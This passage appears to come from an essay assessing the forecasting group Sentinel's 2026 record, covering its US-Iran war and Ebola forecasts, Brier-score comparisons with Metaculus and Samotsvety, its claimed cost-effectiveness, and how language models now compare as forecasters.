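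The forecasters did much worse on how long the conflict would last. In February they generally agreed that the US did not want a long campaign. On 13 April, the day the US began to blockade Iranian ports, they gave a 28% chance that the blockade would still be in place on 1 June. Two weeks later they gave a 47% chance that it would end before June, which implies a 53% chance that it would not. This was a large update in the right direction, since the US did not lift the blockade until 18 June, when an interim peace deal took effect, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026).

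The deal soon collapsed. The forecasters had given a 55% chance (45% to 64%) of more than a month of free shipping through the Strait of Hormuz by 3 November, and did not count passage through an Iranian "toll booth" as free. A week into the deal, Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned ships not to cross without permission (Salem and Giokos, *The US and Iran have a deal on paper*, 2026). By 14 July the US had restored the blockade and was bombing Iran again, according to AP's *Trump backs away from plan to charge fees* (2026). Even if every ship had passed freely until then, the opening would have lasted only 26 days.

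Another truce followed, but in August Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported that neither of the two main diplomatic efforts had led to a lasting agreement. Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026), published on 18 November, describes frozen talks, a continuing blockade and disrupted shipping. CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reports attacks on tankers. The month of free shipping therefore almost certainly did not happen.

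The forecasters had given only a 20% chance (5% to 40%) of "ongoing hostilities" on 3 November. A naval blockade during an unfinished war would satisfy most readings of that loose term. The April brief rightly argued that Middle East conflicts that have lasted this long "tend to drag on", but the forecasters gave more weight to Trump's wish to move on.

Two forecasts about other wars show the same contrast between starting a conflict and ending one. In March 2025 Sentinel gave a 48% chance of a 30-day ceasefire in Ukraine within six months, but none came. When Russia and Ukraine stopped fighting for 32 hours at Easter 2026, Sempere counted it as only their fourth temporary ceasefire since the invasion. Sentinel also gave a 90% chance of US military intervention in Latin America in 2026, and US forces intervened in Venezuela against its president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation of about two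 hours.

The forecasters seem to have underestimated how much harder it is to end a war than to start one, since one side can start a war but usually both have to agree to stop. The evidence for this is limited because most of the misses come from the war with Iran. Another test will come at the end of 2026. In May, after Putin hinted that the war in Ukraine might be nearing its end, the forecasters gave a 35% chance (25% to 50%) that Russia and Ukraine would sign an agreement to end it by then.

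### The Ebola outbreak

On 17 May 2026 the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. ASCP's *WHO Declares Public Health Emergency Over Ebola Outbreak In Congo, Uganda* (2026) reports over 300 suspected cases and 88 deaths by then. The next day, Sentinel published a median forecast of 208 recorded deaths by 13 June. The forecasters' individual medians ranged only from 185 to 230.

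Reported deaths passed that number within eight days. Health.mil's *Health Surveillance Update* (2026), a US military bulletin, lists 223 deaths in Congo by 26 May, but laboratories had confirmed only ten of them as Ebola. If only confirmed deaths count, the forecast was quite good, since Anabwani (2026), in the personal blog *World Dispatch*, puts them at between 170 and just over 190 in mid-June. Sentinel's question referred to "recorded deaths" without specifying whether they had to be confirmed.

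On 25 May the forecasters became far more pessimistic, giving a 90% interval of 870 to 18,000 suspected deaths by the end of June. Reported deaths had been doubling about once a week, and at that rate they would have reached roughly 8,000 after five more weeks. But early in an outbreak, the count also rises because health workers find earlier deaths, which can make the disease seem to spread faster than it does.

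At the end of June, Sentinel's brief put the death toll at 360. The interval could be right only if suspected deaths were more than twice that number, so it was probably too high. The forecast from a week earlier was arguably too low.

Sentinel's forecasts for the whole year also changed quickly. On 25 May, its interval for deaths by the end of 2026 was 3,500 to 200,000, which left about a 5% chance of fewer than 3,500. At the ratio of deaths to cases reported that week, 3,500 deaths would mean around 15,000 cases. On 1 June, after a week in which deaths rose more slowly, the forecasters gave only a 55% chance (35% to 70%) of more than 20,000 confirmed and suspected cases. One slower week could justify some of that change, but hardly all of it.

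Even 55% was a bold forecast, because only one Ebola epidemic, in West Africa from 2014 to 2016, had ever passed 20,000 cases, and the next largest had about 3,500. Confirmed cases in Congo did rise from 105 on 26 May to at least 700 by mid-June, which supports the forecast, although faster testing may explain part of the increase. The forecasters also gave a 68% chance (50% to 85%) of more than ten recorded cases in the US and Europe by the end of the year, and a 37% chance (20% to 50%) that at least two countries besides Congo would each have 1,000 cases.

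### Outcomes of the spring 2026 questions

Several questions from April to June 2026 are hard to score because of their wording. The summary of one brief gave a 50% chance that Iran's Revolutionary Guards would "attack" a US Navy vessel before June, but the text below said "attack and damage". In early May the two sides exchanged fire in the strait, and Washington said it had intercepted "unprovoked Iranian attacks", as the NUS Middle East Institute's *Your Weekly Guide* (2026) reported. That probably counts as an attack, but it may have done no damage.

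The forecasters also gave a 46% chance that the US would resume strikes on Iranian territory before June. Iran accused the US of targeting a tanker in the May clash, but that would not count because the forecast excluded strikes on ships.

The forecasters did better with their 80% chance that negotiations would resume before June. CFR's *Amid Diplomatic Efforts, Hostilities Flare in the Gulf* (2026) describes talks continuing in early May, and by the end of the month negotiators were reportedly close to a 60-day memorandum. However, the question required both delegations to be in the same country.

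Sentinel published two different probabilities that Israel would carry out fewer than 30 strikes against Hezbollah north of Lebanon's Litani River in June. The podcast description has 65% (45% to 80%), but the brief has 48% (20% to 70%) in two places.

On 1 June the forecasters gave a 19% chance (7% to 35%) that Israeli military action would kill at least 10,000 people in Gaza and Lebanon over the next three months. Israeli attacks had killed 2,969 people in Lebanon between 2 March and 16 May, or about 39 a day, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2026). At that rate, about 3,600 people would die in Lebanon in three months, and the total would reach 10,000 only if about 6,400 more died in Gaza, so the forecast allowed for a serious escalation.

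In domestic politics, the forecasters gave a 6.7% chance (4% to 16%) that Trump would permanently leave office before December. An American man of his age has about a 3.5% chance of dying in seven and a half months, so the forecasters added about three points for resignation, removal and any special worry about his health. They disagreed widely on whether the Democrats would win the US Senate, with estimates from 10% to 63% and an aggregate of 41%. Sentinel had given Viktor Orbán a 56% chance of losing Hungary's April election, which he lost.

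Six of the outcomes below remain unconfirmed, and nobody should score them without checking official records.

| Question | Probability | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US still blockading Iran | 28% | 1 June 2026 | Yes |
| US ends the blockade | 47% | End of May | No |
| Iran attacks a US Navy vessel | 50% | End of May | Probably yes, unless damage is required |
| US and Iran resume talks | 80% | End of May | Probably yes |
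| US resumes strikes on Iranian territory | 46% | End of May | Unconfirmed |
| Congress constrains the war | 6% | 1 June | Unconfirmed |
| Fewer than 30 Israeli strikes north of the Litani | 48% or 65% | End of June | Unconfirmed |
| US strikes Cuba | 34% | End of July | Unconfirmed |
| Israeli action kills 10,000 in Gaza and Lebanon | 19% | 1 September | Unconfirmed |
| US-Iran hostilities still going on | 20% | 3 November | Probably yes |
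| Over a month of free shipping through Hormuz | 55% | 3 November | Almost certainly no |
| Democrats win the Senate | 41% | 3 November | Unconfirmed |
| Trump permanently out of office | 6.7% | End of November | Almost certainly no |

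## How accurate the forecasts have been

Sentinel has published one overall figure for its accuracy, a Brier score of 0.1777, which rai and NunoSempere reported alongside a calibration chart in their November 2025 appeal to donors. They warned that it was unclear what to compare the score with, because they don't select questions for difficulty.

### What a score of 0.1777 means

Someone who answers 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25, since every error is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. Sentinel did better than that, but so could someone who knew nothing except how often Sentinel's questions resolve as yes. If a share *b* of them do, and this person answers *b* every time, the score is

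*b*(1 − *b*)² + (1 − *b*)*b*² = *b*(1 − *b*)

If 23% of outcomes are yes, this rule scores 0.177 and matches Sentinel. It beats Sentinel easily at 10%, where it scores 0.09, and falls well behind at 40%, where it scores 0.24. The rule benefits somewhat from hindsight, because nobody knows *b*, the share of yes outcomes, in advance, but people who study the news for a living should still beat it.

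The founders did not give the share of yes outcomes, so nobody else can make this comparison. They also left out the number of questions, the period covered and a list of the scored forecasts. They did not explain whether a question forecast in three successive weeks counts once or three times, which matters because forecasting usually gets easier as the deadline approaches.

The fewer questions a score covers, the more of it could be luck. For a calibrated forecaster answering questions like Sentinel's from spring 2026, chance would typically move the score up or down by about 0.024 over 50 independent questions and by about 0.008 over 400.

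A calibration chart has the same problem. It groups forecasts by probability and plots each group's probability against the share of its events that happened. A group of five forecasts can land far from the ideal line by chance, and the founders' text doesn't give the group sizes. Good calibration alone also doesn't show skill, since the person who always answers *b* is perfectly calibrated.

Other organisations have published more than Sentinel about the accuracy of their forecasts. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers the forecasts that staff at the funder Open Philanthropy make when they investigate grants. It has sections on the number of predictions, calibration, Brier scores and sources of bias.

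In early 2026, a reader asked whether enough forecasts had resolved for Sentinel to publish calibration figures regularly, and another reader seconded the request. Sentinel answered yes, linked to a note on Sempere's Substack profile and offered to mention it in the next newsletter. Brief #26/2026, from late June, still had no running score, though Sentinel did mention two old forecasts in it: a 90% chance that John Bolton, the former national security adviser, would be convicted, and a 66% chance that Alex Bores, a New York politician who co-wrote an AI safety law, would lose a primary. Both happened, but Sentinel chose which old forecasts to mention, so these two can't show how accurate its forecasts have been overall.

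### Comparisons with other forecasters

The founders suggested two yardsticks: Metaculus's scores on AI questions and the scores of individual Samotsvety members. Metaculus, a forecasting website with thousands of users, analysed its 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI. It scored both the community's median forecast and its own "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%.

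| Forecasts | Questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | All topics, number not given | 0.178 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 64 on AI | 0.182 |
| Metaculus community | 64 on AI | 0.207 |
| Metaculus community | All topics | 0.126 or 0.092 |
| Always 50% | Any | 0.25 |

Sentinel is slightly ahead on AI questions but far behind across all topics. The two figures in the fourth row come from a reader's comment on *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*. The post had cited 0.126 from the website's track-record page, and the reader later found 0.092 there for roughly the same period and asked what had changed. Sentinel mostly forecasts wars, politics and epidemics, so the AI comparison isn't obviously the better measure of its accuracy.

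Metaculus explained why such comparisons are weak. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on questions whose true probability is between about 30% and 70%, and Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder than most. In its simulation, a perfectly calibrated community scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time because of luck. Metaculus also averages each forecast over the whole life of a question, including the early months when little is known.

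The scores of Samotsvety's members come from Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site. Samotsvety lists each score beside the median for comparison. Four of these people have written Sentinel's briefs:

| Forecaster | Score | Median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolga Bilge | 0.164 | 0.254 | 0.65 |
| Nuño Sempere | 0.206 | 0.290 | 0.71 |
| Vidur Kapur | 0.276 | 0.372 | 0.74 |
| belikewater (a pseudonym) | 0.208 | 0.253 | 0.82 |

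Kapur's score looks the worst of the four, but Kapur also had the highest median to beat, and did better relative to that median than belikewater did relative to theirs. The ratios of score to median are therefore more informative than the scores alone, and all four ratios are good.

The raw scores also use a different scale, because Good Judgment Open adds the squared error for "no" to the squared error for "yes", which doubles the score on a yes/no question. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5 there, and Sempere's 0.206 corresponds to roughly 0.103 on Metaculus's scale. Sentinel doesn't say which version it used. If it used the doubled one, its 0.1777 would be about 0.089 on the scale of the first table, which would look excellent.

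Samotsvety's tournament results are better evidence of skill, because the competitors faced the same questions. Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland entered CSET-Foretell, later called INFER, as a team. They won in 2020 with a relative score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the second-best team (lower is better). They won again in 2021 with −3.259, against −0.889 for the second-best team and −0.267 for a group of professional forecasters. An average difference between Brier scores can't be as large as 3, so these scores must be totals over many questions, and part of the team's margin may come from answering more questions.

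Only Sempere from that trio forecasts for Sentinel. The other members also have good records, and Kapur came fourth in a Covid forecasting tournament, which is relevant to Sentinel's work on epidemics. A bigger difference is that Sentinel's small part-time team writes its own questions every week, on topics ranging from Ebola to the US Senate. In a tournament, someone else writes the questions and decides the outcomes, and competitors can revise their forecasts for months. The forecasters' talent should carry over to Sentinel, but the size of the margin may not.

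Sentinel has also compared itself with betting markets. In brief #9/2026, Sempere recalled the team's 66% forecast that the US would strike Iran before April and put the Polymarket price at 20.5%. However, Persian Popoff reported a price of 57% for the day before the forecast. The two prices may belong to different days or different contracts. Sentinel's squared error was 0.12, while the market's was 0.18 at 57% and 0.63 at 20.5%. Sentinel was more accurate either way, but only narrowly if the price was 57%.

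### Fourteen questions from spring 2026

A sample chosen by a fixed rule avoids the problem of remembered successes. The summaries of briefs #15 to #22/2026 contain fourteen yes/no questions, already described, whose deadlines have passed. Thirteen concern war and politics, and one concerns US regulation of AI models. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave Sentinel's probabilities would expect about 5.3 yes outcomes, the sum of the probabilities, and a Brier score near 0.193, the average of *p*(1 − *p*). (This uses 65% for the question about Israeli strikes in Lebanon. With Sentinel's other published figure, 48%, the expected values are 5.1 and 0.194.)

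Only six of the fourteen forecasts have outcomes clear enough to score. Six others have unconfirmed outcomes, and the outcome of the one on Iran attacking a US Navy vessel is open to dispute. The question on AI models is also too uncertain to score. "No" seemed likely in May, but in June OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request and was helping to develop a "repeatable process for future model releases".

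| Question | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US still blockading Iran on 1 June | 28% | Yes | 0.518 |
| US ends the blockade before June | 47% | No | 0.221 |
| US and Iran resume talks before June | 80% | Probably yes | 0.040 |
| US-Iran hostilities still going on, 3 November | 20% | Probably yes | 0.640 |
| Over a month of free shipping through Hormuz | 55% | Almost certainly no | 0.303 |
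| Trump permanently out of office before December | 6.7% | Almost certainly no | 0.004 |
| **Average** | | | **0.288** |

If the forecasts on these six questions were calibrated, we would expect 2.4 yes outcomes and a score of 0.180. Three questions resolved yes, which is close, but the actual score was 0.288, worse than a forecast of 50% on every question would have scored.

This is weak evidence against Sentinel. Even if the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do this badly about 11% of the time. They are far from independent, since five concern one war and the two about the blockade are almost the same question worded in opposite ways. The forecasters expected the conflict to wind down sooner than it did, and that one mistake affects the score several times. The question about hostilities contributes more than a third of the total error. If a judge decided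 that a blockade without regular fighting didn't count as hostilities, the average would fall to 0.188.

The missing outcomes could change the result a lot. If they all went the way the forecasters thought likelier, the fourteen questions would score 0.195, almost exactly the score expected from calibrated forecasts. If they all went the other way, the score would be 0.391. The six scored questions may also be an unlucky selection, because a long war generates more reports than a lack of action by Congress on it.

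The rule leaves out some questions too. Brief #15 also gave a 38% chance that traffic through the Strait of Hormuz would return to 60% of its pre-war level by 1 June. Daily traffic stayed well below that level until late June. Adding that question improves the score to 0.267, against an expected 0.188.

Including forecasts that have already come true, such as the 73% chance that Anthropic would release a model better than Mythos Preview by the end of 2026, would enlarge the sample but bias it. Suppose ten questions each ask whether something will happen by December, all with a forecast of 30%. If the forecast is right, about three of the events will happen, perhaps two of them by summer. Scoring only the settled questions in July would count two yeses and no noes, for an average score of 0.49, much worse than the final 0.21. Questions about whether something will last, such as Putin's presidency,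 have the opposite bias, because only a no can settle them early. Scoring questions only after their deadlines avoids both biases.

### Good scores and useful warnings

Sentinel exists to warn of catastrophes, but a good score on monthly questions would not show that it can estimate how likely they are. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance that AI will kill a million people within a single year during the next decade, and another gives 10%, close to Samotsvety's figure. If this doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.01, a difference that would hardly affect an average that included many ordinary questions. A decade without such an event is also only 1.1 times as likely if the first person is right (99% against 90%), so it would be weak evidence for the lower forecast.

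Testing forecasts of rare events takes many forecasts. A team would have to make about 300 independent forecasts at 1% before it would be surprising if none of the events happened. Even then, the result might not apply to unprecedented disasters, because a team can't learn from repeated feedback how often superintelligence kills people, the way it can learn how often ceasefires fail.

A warning can be useful even when the forecast is not very accurate. A precaution that costs $200 and would prevent a $20,000 loss is worth taking at any probability above 1%. Someone who says 5% when the real chance is 3% has made a large relative error but still given the right advice. Even a perfectly accurate forecast is useless as a warning if it arrives after everyone has read the news, or if nobody acts on it.

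The founders' case for Sentinel therefore rests mostly on its focus and its speed, since a weekly team can revise its views every week. They argue that as AI improves, dangers will appear more often and develop faster, so spotting them quickly will matter more. In their view, Epoch AI and METR follow trends that may not continue, and the Forecasting Research Institute spends months or years on academic publications. They also think detailed scenarios like those of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, depend on too many assumptions all being right.

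They also estimated that a fully funded Sentinel would avert 3.5 basis points of existential risk, with a range of 0.4 to 11. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the central estimate is about one chance in 2,900 of preventing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. As a benchmark, they assumed that $20 billion is available to prevent a 10% risk, or $20 million per basis point. With a budget of $1.6 million, Sentinel would cost about $460,000 per basis point, less than a fortieth of the benchmark.

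That estimate is hard to believe because it means Sentinel would remove 1/286 of all existential risk with less than a ten-thousandth of the money. The founders said that it leaves out benefits such as the value of information, but also that it might be too optimistic because it was their own. In the 2024 pitch, Nuño had also acknowledged that people's estimates of their own projects might be too optimistic.

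Saul Munn, who supported the project, listed the main uncertainties on the same Manifund page. A catastrophe of the right kind has to be coming, Sentinel has to forecast it, and somebody then has to prevent it or reduce the harm. The estimate therefore depends on several steps all happening, the same weakness the founders see in long AI scenarios. The last step is the most doubtful, because the estimate assumes full funding, including for emergency response, which had none. The founders wrote that "a big chunk" of Sentinel's impact depends on how people use its forecasts in a crisis.

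Donors had noticed this problem earlier. JS Denain, who gave money in 2024, wrote that the newsletter's value so far had come entirely from learning interesting things, not from making different decisions. Denain still expected to hear from Sentinel sooner than from anyone else if bird flu became dangerous, and liked the response team as a risky bet. Another commenter, ampdot, doubted that volunteers could respond quickly without a lot of preparation, and asked to see operational documents. Sur replied that there were none yet, only the newsletter and a Slack workspace for raising the alarm.

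By late 2025 the founders could name readers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and in the US government, so a warning would reach some people with the power to act, though nobody knows whether they would act. A reader suggested that the team earn money on prediction markets, which would have given it a public measure of its skill. Sempere replied that doing this well would take too much time, but that it was an option if Sentinel failed.

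### Language models as forecasters

Language models now forecast almost as well as the best humans, though the gap depends on the test. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 173 AI forecasting programs and 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions and, as a team, beat the best programs. The model that matched superforecasters in July did so on a different test, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench.

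The models in the second test may have been newer, but the questions also differ. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates the rest automatically from databases of share prices, armed conflicts and the like. A model can answer many of the generated questions by extrapolating from a long series of past values. Sentinel's forecasters mostly ask about events with few precedents, such as a US blockade of Iran, so the Metaculus result is probably a better guide to how these forecasters would compare with a model today.
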